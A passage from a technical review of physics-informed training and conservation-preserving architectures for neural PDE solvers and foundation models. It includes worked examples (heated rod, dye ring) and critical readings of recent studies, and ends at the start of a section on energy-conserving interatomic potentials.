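The first version handled one space dimension. *PDEformer-2* (2025) extends the idea to two and was pretrained on 40 terabytes of simulations that vary in equation type, domain shape, boundary conditions and number of fields. It makes zero-shot predictions for familiar kinds of equation but needs fine-tuning for unfamiliar ones, where it adapts faster than specialised networks and reaches lower errors when samples are few. A graph can therefore represent an equation that the network can't yet solve. Because the coefficients are inputs, one can also search for the values that make the predictions match a set of measurements. The researchers recovered unknown constants and whole unknown fields in this way.

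### Penalising the residual

The second use of the equation is the penalty on the PDE residual. A small example shows how it works. A uniformly heated rod of length 1, with both ends held at temperature zero, settles into a profile u that satisfies

−u″ = 8,  u(0) = u(1) = 0.

This is a one-dimensional Poisson equation, and its exact solution is u = 4x(1 − x). On a grid with spacing h = 0.25 there are three interior points, where the exact values are 0.75, 1 and 0.75. The standard finite-difference formula estimates the left-hand side at each point from its neighbours:

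−u″(xᵢ) ≈ (2uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₊₁) / h².

At the first interior point this gives (1.5 − 0 − 1)/0.0625 = 8, as the equation requires.

Suppose a network predicts 0.8 instead of 0.75 at the first point and gets the other two right. The formula gives 9.6 at the first point, 7.2 at the second and 8 at the third. The residuals are 1.6, −0.8 and 0, so the errors at the first two points are 20% and 10% of the required value of 8. Training on the squared residuals pushes the 0.8 down without anyone having to supply the correct value of 0.75.

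The solution must also satisfy the boundary conditions at the ends of the rod. The function 4x(1 − x) + x satisfies −u″ = 8 exactly but is wrong at the right-hand end. Training with a residual loss therefore requires either a second penalty for the boundary conditions or a model designed to enforce them.

The residual also weights errors differently from an ordinary error measure. A smooth arch-shaped error over the rod, 0.05 high in the middle, changes −u″ by at most 6%, while an error of the same size that zigzags between neighbouring points changes it by 34%. The gap widens on finer grids.

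### Fine-tuning Poseidon with the penalty

*Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations* (Medvedev, Armbruster et al., 2026) adds such a penalty when fine-tuning Poseidon, a model pretrained only on fluid flow. The main task is to predict the steady temperature on a square from a map of heat sources, which means solving the two-dimensional Poisson equation. Padding the output with zeros at the edge enforces the boundary condition, so the penalty covers only the equation itself. The training sources are sums of round Gaussian blobs.

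The team compared a data-only version, a physics-only version that used no solutions, and a hybrid that weighted both losses equally. On new blob sources, the hybrid with one labelled sample (a source map paired with the solver's solution) did about as well as the data-only version with 32.

With 2,048 labelled samples, the data-only version had a much lower error than the physics-only one, but its predictions satisfied the equation poorly. Medvedev and colleagues infer that it had learned to map one image to another without learning the physics. The rod example suggests a milder reading, because faint ripples between neighbouring grid points barely affect the average error but have a large effect on the residual. A model could therefore have the overall solution right and still have a high residual. Either way, a low error does not guarantee a low residual, which matters to anyone who needs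 derivatives of the prediction, such as a heat flux.

For the OOD test, the team made 50 sources in very different shapes, including checkerboards, spirals, stripes and polygons. With one labelled sample, only the hybrid did well. However, its training also included unlabelled sources generated on the fly from these same families of shapes, so it had already seen these kinds of input, though not their solutions. Its error was sometimes lower on the unusual shapes than on blobs. Extra labelled blobs hardly improved its performance on the unusual shapes, probably because they reduced those shapes' share of the training mixture.

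The physics-only Poseidon is a cleaner test because it trained only on blob sources. With one sample, it did poorly on the unusual shapes, as did the data-only version. The networks trained from scratch provide better evidence for the penalty. A Fourier neural operator trained on the residual, also with blob sources only, performed more consistently on the unusual shapes than one trained on solutions.

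The hybrid result is still useful in practice, because an engineer who knows which shapes to expect can generate sources with almost no computation and train on them without running a solver. But this brings the new conditions inside the training distribution, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle a shape that nobody anticipated. The equation is also easy, because it is linear and does not depend on time, and Medvedev and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

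### Why residual losses are hard to train

Even the three-point rod shows one difficulty. When the first value is 0.8 and the others are correct, the first training step lowers the 0.8 but also raises the middle value, which was already correct, by four fifths as much. Training eventually removes the errors, but it takes an indirect route to the answer.

Finer grids make this much worse. With 128 intervals, the most jagged error changes the residual about 6,600 times as much as the smoothest error of the same height, and in a squared loss the ratio is about 44 million. Training steps small enough to keep the jagged errors from growing hardly reduce the smooth ones, which usually matter most. Pretraining may help, since a pretrained network can start with the broad shape roughly right and use the penalty to correct the details.

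This difficulty can lead to large errors. On a benchmark with two reacting and diffusing chemicals, a physics-informed neural network, which is trained to make the residual small, had an error of 0.19 after 15,000 training passes, while a Fourier neural operator trained on 900 simulations had an error of 0.0081. Choosing the weight of the penalty is another problem. Medvedev and colleagues gave both losses equal weight and kept Poseidon's original training settings, so better tuning might have changed their comparison.

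### Solving for the last layer

Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, avoid most of this difficulty by fitting only the last layer of a network to the equation. Their method, NOVA, treats the prediction as a weighted sum of the feature maps f₁, f₂, … that the earlier layers produce:

u = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

If the equation is linear, its residual is linear in the weights θ, and the best weights solve a least-squares problem,

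minimise ‖Aθ − b‖² + λ‖θ‖².

Here A contains the equation's left-hand side applied to each feature map, with extra rows for the boundary and starting conditions, and b contains the values they should equal. A computer solves this system in one step, without gradient descent. For the heated rod, if one feature map were x(1 − x), the equation would require 2θ = 8, so θ = 4. For a nonlinear equation, the method holds part of each nonlinear term fixed at its latest estimate, solves, and repeats. In a rollout, it solves for new weights at every time step.

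The earlier layers get only five passes over the training data. NOVA also tries 200 network architectures and keeps the one with the lowest validation error after the last-layer solve. Wei, Ooi and colleagues compared NOVA with data-only networks under several distribution shifts.

| System | Shift | Data-only error | NOVA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reacting chemicals | Geometric starting patterns instead of random ones | 0.35 and 0.79 | 0.0046 |
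| Steady flow through channels | Four inlets instead of one to three | 0.51 | 0.095 |
| Nonlinear heat equation | Three new source terms | 0.45 to 0.97 | 0.0026 to 0.030 |

NOVA's error was 5 to 173 times lower, with an average of 99. The gain was smallest for channel flow, the problem closest to engineering practice, where NOVA's error also rose from 0.044 to 0.095 under the shift.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows that the equation accounts for nearly all of NOVA's improvement. When trained on data alone for 500 passes, NOVA's chosen architecture had an error of 0.31 on the geometric starting patterns, about as bad as an ordinary image network's. With the last-layer solve, its error was 0.0046. Architectures that the search had ranked lower reached 0.0060 and 0.0092 with the same solve, so the search reduced the error by at most a factor of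 two.

Wei, Ooi and colleagues call the adaptation zero-shot because it needs no new data, but NOVA recomputes part of the network for each problem. This makes it resemble a conventional solver whose building blocks are learned in training. The data-only networks in the OOD tests had no access to the new equation, so the comparison measures how much that access helps. A conventional solver given the same amount of computation would be a stronger baseline.

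The researchers also used NOVA's pressure predictions to steer a generative model that designs fluidic chips, small devices that move liquid through channels. When checked with a conventional solver, the ten resulting designs had a pressure drop about 15% lower on average than unsteered designs. Steering with the data-only network made no significant difference.

### Constraints on a power grid

The rod's equation and boundary conditions have exactly one solution. In many engineering problems the equations have more than one, so a penalty for violating them can't by itself determine which to choose. An example is AC optimal power flow, which means choosing the generator outputs that minimise total cost while power balances at every node of the grid and no line exceeds its limit. Operators have to solve this problem repeatedly for thousands of possible situations.

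Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, trained graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines of a grid, on solved cases from several standard grids. They compared a data-only loss with an augmented Lagrangian. For the balance equations, whose violations form a list r, the augmented loss is

loss = data misfit + λ·r + (ρ/2)‖r‖²,

with similar terms for the limits. From time to time, training updates the multipliers by λ ← λ + ρr, so a violation that persists becomes more and more expensive. This removes the need to guess one fixed penalty weight at the start.

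The zero-shot test used grids that were absent from training. The numbers in the first column are the numbers of nodes in each grid.

| Training grids → test grid | Violation, data only | Violation, with penalties | Solution error, data only | Solution error, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 → 57 | 2.06 | 0.23 | 5.30 | 5.31 |
| 30 → 118 | 3.77 | 1.26 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 57 and 118 → 30 | 2.29 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
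| 30 and 118 → 57 | 1.48 | 0.018 | 5.63 | 5.23 |
| 30 and 57 → 118 | 12.3 | 0.91 | 6.17 | 2.84 |

The penalties cut violations by a factor of 3 to 82 on every unfamiliar grid, but the error in the solution barely changed in four of the five tests. This is consistent with the problem, because many generator settings satisfy the balance equations and typically only one is the cheapest. The penalty moves a prediction towards a physically possible state but does not account for cost.

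Even with adaptive multipliers, the method was sensitive to its settings and took longer to pretrain. The team searched automatically over penalty schedules and step sizes to keep training stable. The constraint is still soft, and the remaining errors were largest at high load and at nodes with many connections, where they would do most harm. Li, Jin and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a conventional solver and using the surrogate for screening. A follow-up paper, *LUMINA* (2026), benchmarks these losses under equal tuning budgets and measures violations in a way that is comparable across grid sizes.

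### A solver that corrects the model's own rollouts

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only states from a reference simulation, so it doesn't prepare a network for the states its own errors lead to in a rollout. Suppose a surrogate for the pendulum has drifted to 21° when the true angle is 20°. If training compares its next prediction with the reference path, the network has to learn to jump back to that path, which no real pendulum does. In a chaotic system, the two paths soon diverge so far that the reference is a meaningless target.

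*Solver-as-Teacher* (Wei, Li and Thuerey, 2026) instead starts a numerical solver from the 21° state and uses its answer as the target. During training, the network predicts several steps, each from its previous prediction. From each state it reaches, the solver runs a few steps under the true equation, and the loss compares the network's later predictions with the solver's. The solver can be any existing program, because training doesn't need derivatives through it. Li, Song and colleagues had restarted a solver from predicted states to measure a network's errors, and this method uses the same restart to correct them.

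The team fine-tuned six pretrained models, including DPOT, MPP, Poseidon and MORPH, on seven systems, although no model ran on all seven. With familiar coefficients, a variant of the method had the lowest 50-step error in 23 of 24 pairings of model and system. The team then changed the coefficients, for example to make a flow more turbulent, and tested the models without further training. The table gives the average error over four models in 2D and three in 3D. "Rollout training" means training the network on its own rollouts, with the reference simulation as the target.

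| System, with shifted coefficients | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rollout training | Solver as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 2D | 0.086 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 2D | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Forced flow, 2D | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| Burgers, 3D | 0.0175 | 0.0131 | 0.0129 |
| Forced flow, 3D | 1.07 | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 3D | 2.68 | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| Decaying turbulence, 3D | 0.249 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

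The solver-taught models had the lowest average error on all seven shifts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, they cut error by 8% to 23% in 2D, 26% for 3D Burgers, and 82% to 93% on the other three systems in 3D. But rollout training without the solver achieved most of the large gains, and the solver's corrections then cut the remaining error by 1% to 15%. The 3D averages also include P3D-S, a model that takes a single frame as input and did very badly under ordinary fine-tuning. On the 3D Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system with familiar coefficients, its error fell from 6.2 to 0.25.

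The method remains less accurate on new coefficients in the 2D forced flow, where the best average error was 0.54 on the training coefficients and 2.27 on the shifted ones. In the basic formulation, the network maps one state to the next without taking the coefficients as input, and the solver corrections used in training reflect only the old coefficients. This training can make the network more stable, but it doesn't provide the new viscosity. Combining solver corrections with an equation-aware network would address this, since the solver could supply targets for many coefficients and the network would receive the relevant ones as input.

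The student's accuracy depends on the quality of its teacher. When Wei, Li and Thuerey replaced the solver with a larger neural network, the student did worse on average on every system than it had with the solver, and the procedure took 6 to 11 times as long for 3D Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. A poor solver can also harm the student. On 2D Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, a solver on too coarse a grid blew up after 36 steps, and the student's error rose from 0.090 to 0.268.

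### When the equation is unknown

All of these methods need a known equation to supply the coefficients, compute the residual or run the solver, and for many systems, such as a living cell, no such equation is known. A wrong equation may be worse than none, just as built-in energy conservation causes errors in a model of a pendulum with air drag. Wei, Li and Thuerey have not tested their method with incomplete or mistaken equations.

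Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed Temporal Alignment for Auto-regressive PDE Foundation Models*, weaken the requirement to know the equation in advance by inferring one from the data. Their method, PITA, computes a library of candidate terms, such as u, ∂u/∂x and u ∂u/∂x, on the true input frames and looks for a small set of coefficients that reproduces the observed rate of change. It then does the same with the network's predicted frames. If the true frames give a heat equation with α = 0.10 and the predictions give 0.07, the network is spreading heat too slowly. One penalty measures this disagreement, and another measures the residual of the inferred equation. PITA adjusts the loss weights during training, which gave an error about 9% lower than weights chosen by hand.

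PITA reduced error on long rollouts of familiar systems by 30% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its benefit on unfamiliar systems is less clear. Zhu and colleagues state an average reduction of 37.8% for fine-tuning on Burgers' equation, which was absent from pretraining, but their table shows reductions of 1%, 14% and 4% for three sizes of DPOT. Wei, Li and Thuerey also tested PITA, with mixed results. On the 2D forced flow, it cut MPP's error from 1.43 to 0.84 but raised DPOT's from 0.23 to 0.37.

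PITA can only find equations whose terms are in its library, and noisy measurements make the search harder. It also adds 23% to 42% to the computing time. An ablation on Burgers' equation suggests that having the right terms is only part of the reason it works. The error over a full rollout was 0.0186 with data alone and 0.0078 with the complete library. It was 0.0109 when the library had no spatial derivatives and so could express neither of the equation's two terms. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on having the correct equation. Zhu and colleagues attribute that part of the improvement to the data loss and to the requirement that predicted and true frames imply the same coefficients, even when those coefficients belong to the wrong terms.

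## Conservation laws built into the architecture

A penalty on the PDE residual reduces violations of a physical law but doesn't rule them out. If the law fixes a total, such as the mass of fluid in a closed tank, a designer can rule out violations by having the network predict how much of the quantity moves from place to place, rather than the amount at each place. Whatever leaves one place arrives at another, so the network's forecasts can't change the total.

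### What leaves one cell enters its neighbour

The idea of building conservation laws into the architecture comes from the finite-volume method, a standard way to solve PDEs numerically. It divides space into cells, records how much each cell holds and computes how much crosses each face between neighbours. Suppose four cells in a ring hold 4, 2, 1 and 3 grams of dye, and a network predicts the transfers from each cell to the next as 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0 grams. The −0.3 means that 0.3 grams move backwards, from the fourth cell to the third.

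| Cell | Before | Received from previous cell | Passed to next cell | After | After, with every transfer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Total | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |

Each transfer enters the sum twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so the total stays at 10 grams. Any four numbers would give the same total, including the output of an untrained network. The last column shows that a prediction can conserve dye and still be incorrect. The network has every sign wrong there, so dye flows from dilute cells to concentrated ones, the opposite of diffusion, but the total is still 10 grams.

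Some conserved quantities, such as the energy of a pendulum or a molecule, don't pass between cells, so conserving them takes other designs. For example, a model can derive forces from an energy function or use symplectic updates, a type of time step that keeps energy errors from building up.

### FluxNet

Most networks of this kind predict a flux, or rate of flow, and multiply it by the length of the time step. When steps are long, this can remove more material than a cell contains. If the first cell holds 4 grams of dye and starts by losing 0.5 grams per second, a ten-second step removes 5 grams. In reality the flow would slow as the cell emptied. Solvers that work this way must obey the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, Δt ≤ Δx/v, where Δt is the time step, Δx is the cell width and v is the fastest speed in the system. Nothing may cross more than one cell per step, so a finer grid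 requires shorter steps.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FluxNet*, have the network predict the total amount that moves during the whole step. If F(i→j) is the amount that cell i sends to cell j, the update is

new uᵢ = uᵢ − (everything i sends) + (everything i receives).

The update doesn't multiply the transfers by a time step, so the CFL limit doesn't arise. The network learns from data how much a slowing flow delivers in ten seconds. Dye that travels four cells in one step still needs a transfer that reaches four cells, so the designer has to widen the neighbourhood for longer steps. The argument from the ring proves conservation for any neighbourhood in which every cell that can send to another can also receive from it.

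FluxNet can also keep a quantity from falling below zero. For each cell, the network outputs a fraction α between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its contents the cell sends away, and a set of shares that add up to 1, which divide that amount among its neighbours. With α = 0.6 and shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the third cell in the ring would send 0.45 and 0.15 grams and keep 0.4. Because a cell can't send more than it holds or receive a negative amount, its contents never fall below zero. FluxNet enforces an upper limit the same way, by capping what a cell can receive.

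For quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as the density of cars on a road, FluxNet averages two sets of transfers, each of which respects one limit. This conserves the total exactly, but predictions can still fall outside the limits. In a traffic test, 0.59% of predicted densities were below zero, typically by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The cap also improves accuracy. In a test on a substance that drifts and spreads, a version with unrestricted transfers conserved the total equally well, but its error was 12 times that of the capped version and varied widely between training runs. Unrestricted transfers can include large opposing flows that nearly cancel, and small mismatches between them grow during a rollout.

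### CLNO

FluxNet's transfers connect the cells of a fixed grid. CLNO (Wang, Li and Zou, 2026), a model of compressible gas flow, instead uses larger cells of a fixed physical size, each covering several grid points. A finer grid puts more points in each cell without changing the cells.

The model first records each cell's total mass, momentum and energy, along with a learned summary of the detail inside it. A network then predicts a single flux for each face, and the update subtracts it from the cell on one side and adds it to the cell on the other. Finally, another network fills in the detail using patterns that average exactly zero over the cell, so the detail can't change the cell's totals. For example, if the second cell of the ring ends the step with an average of 2.3, its halves might hold 2.5 and 2.1.

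CLNO also takes as input the flow's Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, and its Mach number, the ratio of the fluid's speed to the speed of sound. As in the equation-aware networks, these numbers scale and shift the network's internal channels, so a single set of weights can model several kinds of flow.

### Correcting the total after each step

A simpler approach lets any network predict the next state, then applies a fixed rule to restore the conserved total. Suppose the true next state of the ring is 3.5, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.7, and a network gets the first three cells right but predicts 3.1 for the fourth. The predicted total is 10.4 instead of 10, so the rule subtracts 0.1 from every cell, which gives 3.4, 2.2, 1.4 and 3.0. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.16 to 0.12, but the three cells that were exactly right are now off by 0.1.

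Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws*, proved that shifting a prediction uniformly to correct its total never increases its squared error, provided the true total is constant. The shift removes the part of the squared error due to a wrong average but not the part due to a wrong pattern, so it helps only as much as the total had drifted. When they applied it to already trained networks, error fell in all 30 pairings of five networks and six problems. On shallow water, where totals had drifted by 0.7% to 3.4%, error fell by only 1% to 3%. The largest reduction was 31%, for a network whose total heat was off by more than 100%.

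Training the network with the correction in place often helped more, by up to 38%, but the proof doesn't cover the effect on training. In two of the 30 pairings, error rose by about 20%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, train a small extra component to decide where the correction should go:

corrected field = U + (m₀ − M) A.

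U is the prediction, M is its total, m₀ is the correct total, and A is a list of weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give the uniform shift. Weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would have removed the whole error in the ring example. A related formula conserves sums of squares, such as the total probability in quantum mechanics. The method enforces only one law at a time.

Liu and colleagues also tried projection, which replaces each prediction with the nearest field that has the right total. On an equation for materials that separate into two phases, this raised a Fourier neural operator's error from 2% to nearly 100%. For a simple total, projection just shifts the whole prediction uniformly, which can't make it worse. The failure therefore probably arose in training, where they had also applied the projection.

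Correction can also handle a total that changes, if the model predicts what enters and leaves. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) adds this to FuXi, a weather model. The network predicts the energy that crosses the top of the atmosphere and the Earth's surface, and a fixed rule rescales the temperature everywhere so that the atmosphere's energy changes by the matching amount. This reduced the energy imbalance from about 10¹⁶ watts to about 10⁹ watts.

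All of these rules act on the whole domain at once. Subtracting 0.1 from every cell in effect moves dye across the ring instantly, and it would make a cell that holds 0.05 grams negative. Rescaling avoids negative amounts, but it fails for momentum, whose total can be zero because opposite directions cancel. Transfers between neighbours avoid these problems, but the designer has to build the whole network around them, whereas a correction works with almost any network.

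### Accuracy over short forecasts

Correction usually reduces one-step error modestly. In Liu and colleagues' tests of mass conservation, the learned correction cut a Fourier neural operator's error by 3% to 18%, though it halved a U-Net's error on shallow water. Adding the same component without the conservation rule brought no clear gain, so the improvement came from the rule, not the additional weights.

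*Benchmarking Long Roll-outs of Auto-regressive Neural Operators* (Current, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) corrected mass by rescaling and momentum by shifting. With these corrections, the one-step error of a small DPOT network fell from 0.049 to 0.045 on slow gas flow at Mach 0.1, but rose from 0.086 to 0.089 at Mach 1.0.

Building in conservation also improves short forecasts only slightly. In a 20-frame forecast of two-dimensional flow, CLNO's error was 1.19% and a Fourier neural operator's was 1.43%. On a finer grid the two errors were almost equal.

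The choice of network can matter more than the form of the transfers. In a traffic test with short time steps, FluxGNN, a flux-rate model built on a graph network, had less than a third of FluxNet's error. Adding FluxNet's capped transfers to FluxGNN reduced its error by 23%.

### Stability in long rollouts

The benefits are larger in long forecasts, where small violations accumulate. Lan and colleagues compared the approaches on forecasts twice as long as the training rollouts. The table gives the average error in water depth or traffic density, multiplied by 1,000.

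| Problem and base network | No constraint | Penalty in the loss | Correction after each step | FluxNet transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water, convolutional | 72.8 | 24.9 | 9.4 | 1.75 |
| Shallow water, Fourier | 5.9 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Traffic, convolutional | 8.1 | 8.8 | Not tested | 2.8 |
| Traffic, Fourier | 7.3 | 8.4 | Not tested | 3.2 |

FluxNet's transfers had the lowest error in all four rows, and in three of them the penalty made the forecast worse than no constraint. On shallow water, the correction kept the depth non-negative and the mass exact but left large errors in total momentum. FluxNet's lead there isn't due to conservation alone, because its shallow-water version also has built-in rules that moving water carries its momentum with it and that the pressure term scales with the square of the depth.

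The long-step test shows the difference between amounts and rates most clearly. When the time step was five times longer, FluxNet's traffic error rose from 0.0012 to 0.0050, while FluxGNN's rose from 0.0004 to 0.115, which makes its forecast useless.

Correcting the conserved totals lengthens accurate rollouts only slightly. Current and colleagues trained their models on five-step rollouts and ran them for 50 steps. With correction, DPOT's forecast stayed above 90% correlation with the true flow for 28 steps on average, compared with 25 without it. Part of this gain may come from a change of variables, because the corrected models predicted momentum and energy while the others predicted velocity and pressure. All the networks lost the finest detail of the flow, which correcting the totals does not restore.

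An ablation of CLNO separates the effect of conservation from the rest of the design. The full model's error over 160 frames was 1.38%. It rose to 1.95% when Wang and colleagues replaced the shared fluxes with a free update for each cell, and to 3.35% when they kept the fluxes but removed the fine detail. They chose the two of the ten test flows where both changes did the most harm, so the typical benefit of the fluxes is probably smaller.

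### Outside the training conditions

CLNO has the more direct tests of distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained it on one-dimensional flows at nine pairs of Reynolds and Mach numbers, with Reynolds numbers from 5,500 to 9,500 and Mach numbers of 0.35 and 0.45. For testing, they held out one pair inside this range and added one outside it. They compared CLNO with LNO, the local model without conservation that it extends; a Fourier neural operator; and DeepONet, which processes the input field and the output position in separate networks. The table gives the error over 64 frames, averaged over ten starting fields, and the error in the conserved totals.

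| Model | Forecast error, inside (7,500 and 0.45) | Forecast error, outside (5,000 and 0.50) | Error in totals, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLNO | 0.14% | 0.51% | 0.000002% |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.75% | 3.97% | 0.92% |
| DeepONet | 1.23% | 6.79% | 0.058% |
| LNO | 437% | 38,009% | 113,680% |

CLNO was the most accurate model at both pairs of Reynolds and Mach numbers. The pair inside the training range combines values that each appeared in training, but not together. The other pair is only a small extrapolation, with a Reynolds number about 9% below the lowest in training and a Mach number about 11% above the highest. Conservation doesn't fully explain the ranking, since DeepONet kept the conserved totals much more accurately than the Fourier neural operator but forecast the flow less well. Nobody repeated the ablation at these pairs, so how much of CLNO's advantage comes from conservation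 is unknown.

Other tests applied networks trained only on periodic domains to problems with open boundaries and sudden jumps. For a drifting jump in density, CLNO's error was 0.9% and the Fourier neural operator's was 22%. For a jump in pressure, CLNO's error rose to 9.4%, while the other models' errors were 34% to 46%. A conventional formula computes the flow through CLNO's open boundaries, so the network doesn't have to generalise to them.

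When the domain was extended by half in each direction with the same weights, CLNO's error on a two-dimensional flow rose from 1.2% to 3.3%, while the Fourier neural operator's rose from 1.4% to 14.8%. The test used a single starting field. Local designs are naturally suited to larger domains because their rule for passing material between neighbouring cells doesn't depend on the number of cells.

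Lan and colleagues tested FluxNet on longer rollouts, but tested each network only on the equation it was trained on. In their traffic experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the network handled the boundary. On a road with fixed densities at its ends, a version that treated the road as a loop had an error of 0.072. Adding "ghost cells", extra cells beyond each end that hold the known boundary values, reduced the error to 0.0012.

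### What the guarantee costs

Correction takes little extra compute. It added at most 8% to the running time in Dong and colleagues' timings, and it lengthened FuXi's single-step training from about 50 to 60 minutes per epoch. CLNO took about three times as long as a Fourier neural operator on two-dimensional flows, six times as long in the Reynolds–Mach test and nine times as long for the pressure jump.

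FluxNet's speed depends on the step length. In simulations of an alloy separating into two phases, it took almost twice as long as a conventional solver on the same graphics processor when each of its steps covered 10 solver steps. It was 3.8 times faster than the solver at 100 solver steps and 17.3 times faster at 1,000. The error at 1,000 was about four times the error at 100, although the statistics of the alloy's pattern remained realistic. Lan and colleagues could train each of these networks on a single simulation because a local rule applies at every cell and moment. They trained each network only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

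### Why foundation models don't yet work this way

All the conserving designs above are surrogates for one equation or one family. FluxNet uses separate weights for each of its four problems, and CLNO for one dimension, two dimensions and the Reynolds–Mach study. Other designs are similarly narrow. *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs* (2026) puts a learned flux into a finite-volume scheme for equations with a single conserved quantity. *A meshfree exterior calculus for generalizable and data-efficient learning of physics* (2026) extends learned fluxes to scattered points, with exact conservation for any network weights, but its argument for generalisation applies within one PDE family. Even the DPOT that Current and colleagues corrected was a 4.8-million-parameter version trained on single datasets, not the pretrained model.

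The large pretrained models have no such structure and drift in long rollouts. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus on six systems and trained two other networks from scratch. In 140 of 144 cases, the average error over the full rollout exceeded the error over its early frames, typically by a factor of two. The number of cases that beat a prediction of the field's average fell from 104 over the early frames to 53 over the full rollout. Park and colleagues didn't measure conserved totals, so it is unclear how much of the error growth a conserving design would prevent.

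One obstacle is that pretraining data mix conserved and non-conserved quantities. Many datasets store velocity, which, unlike momentum, isn't conserved, and Current and colleagues had to convert their data to density, momentum and energy first. In a reaction–diffusion system, the chemicals turn into one another, so the total of each one changes. A general network would need information about which fields to conserve in each dataset. Some training methods also interfere with conservation. Current and colleagues point out that the noise DPOT adds to its inputs changes their totals, which then no longer match those of the targets.

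With open boundaries, the model also needs information about what crosses the edge. FluxNet needs the boundary values and CLNO needs the boundary conditions, but GPhyT receives only a few earlier frames. Lan and colleagues have tested their ghost cells only in one dimension with fixed boundary values.

Unknown sources are even harder to handle. Gas that cools by radiation loses energy everywhere, and a stirring force adds momentum. FluxNet covers only systems without sources, and Lan and colleagues suggest alternating its transport step with a separate step for the source. This works if the source is known, but a network that has to learn the source can create or destroy any amount of a quantity, so the guarantee no longer holds for that quantity.

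FluxNet's neighbourhood must suit its time step, which fits poorly with GPhyT's deliberate mixing of time steps in training. *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections* (2025) notes more broadly that architectural guarantees need a custom design for each type of constraint, and that conservation laws don't ensure a consistent evolution in time.

Researchers have begun adding conservation to pretrained models at inference time. ICON, an in-context operator network, infers an equation from example inputs and outputs in its prompt. *PDE Generalization of In-Context Operator Networks* (2024) trained it on one-dimensional conservation laws whose flux is a cubic function of the conserved quantity u. It also worked for some other flux functions without fine-tuning.

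*Chain of Operators* (2026) wraps a frozen, pretrained ICON in a short program that rescales the prompt, runs the network, reverses the rescaling and restores the total mass. The program reduced one-step error by 33% to 51% on three non-cubic flux functions. An automated search had tuned it on one of the three, and the gains extended to the other two. The test covers new equations, but only within a single family, and mass conservation is only one of several operations that could account for the gain.

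*Towards Reasoning for PDE Foundation Models* (2025) uses conservation to choose between predictions. A pretrained model generates many candidates for the next state, and each is scored on how well it conserves mass, momentum or energy. This requires no change to the network, but the chosen prediction will still lose mass if every candidate does.

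## Symmetry and energy conservation in models of atoms

Large pretrained models of fluids rarely have conservation laws built in, but many large pretrained models of atoms do. They conserve energy by computing every force from a single energy function.

An interatomic potential is a function V that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their potential energy. The force on atom j follows from it:

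fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ,

where rⱼ is the atom's position. Each atom is pulled in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The pendulum works the same way. The derivative of its potential energy mgℓ(1 − cos θ), with the sign reversed, is −mgℓ sin θ, the torque that pulls the bob back down. For a water molecule, V is one number, and its derivatives give nine force components, three for each atom.

In molecular dynamics, a program uses these forces and Newton's laws to simulate how the atoms move, in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A program can also use the forces to find a low-energy arrangement of the atoms. Accurate energies and forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that is too slow for large systems or long simulations, so researchers train networks on DFT results and use them as faster substitutes. A universal potential is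 the foundation-model version, a single network trained on structures from across the periodic table. One widely used training set, OMat24, contains 118 million structures.

### Why the forces should come from one energy

A network can also skip the energy and output the forces directly. Suppose such a network has learned this force for a single atom in a plane:

F(x, y) = (−y, x).

On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, an atom at angle φ is at (cos φ, sin φ), and the force on it is (−sin φ, cos φ). This force has length 1 and always points in the direction of anticlockwise travel. Work is force times distance along the path, so the force does 1 × 2π = 2π units of work on the atom over one anticlockwise lap. The atom returns to its starting point with 2π more units of kinetic energy, and every further lap adds the same amount, so the network's forces do not conserve energy.

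When a model computes forces as the gradient of its predicted potential energy V, the work they do between points A and B is V(A) − V(B), so they do no net work around a closed path. This hard constraint holds for any network weights, although a simulation's finite time step still causes small energy errors. But the conserved energy is only the network's estimate.

In practice, direct-force networks produce realistic forces with a little swirl. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) measures the swirl from the Jacobian, the table of how each force component changes with each coordinate. This table is symmetric for gradient forces but not for (−y, x), where ∂Fₓ/∂y is −1 and ∂F_y/∂x is +1. The measure, λ, is the size of the table's antisymmetric part divided by the size of the whole table, so it ranges from 0 for gradient forces to 1 for a pure swirl. On liquid water,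 λ was 0.004 for a network trained specifically on water and about 0.015 for a general-purpose model called Orb.

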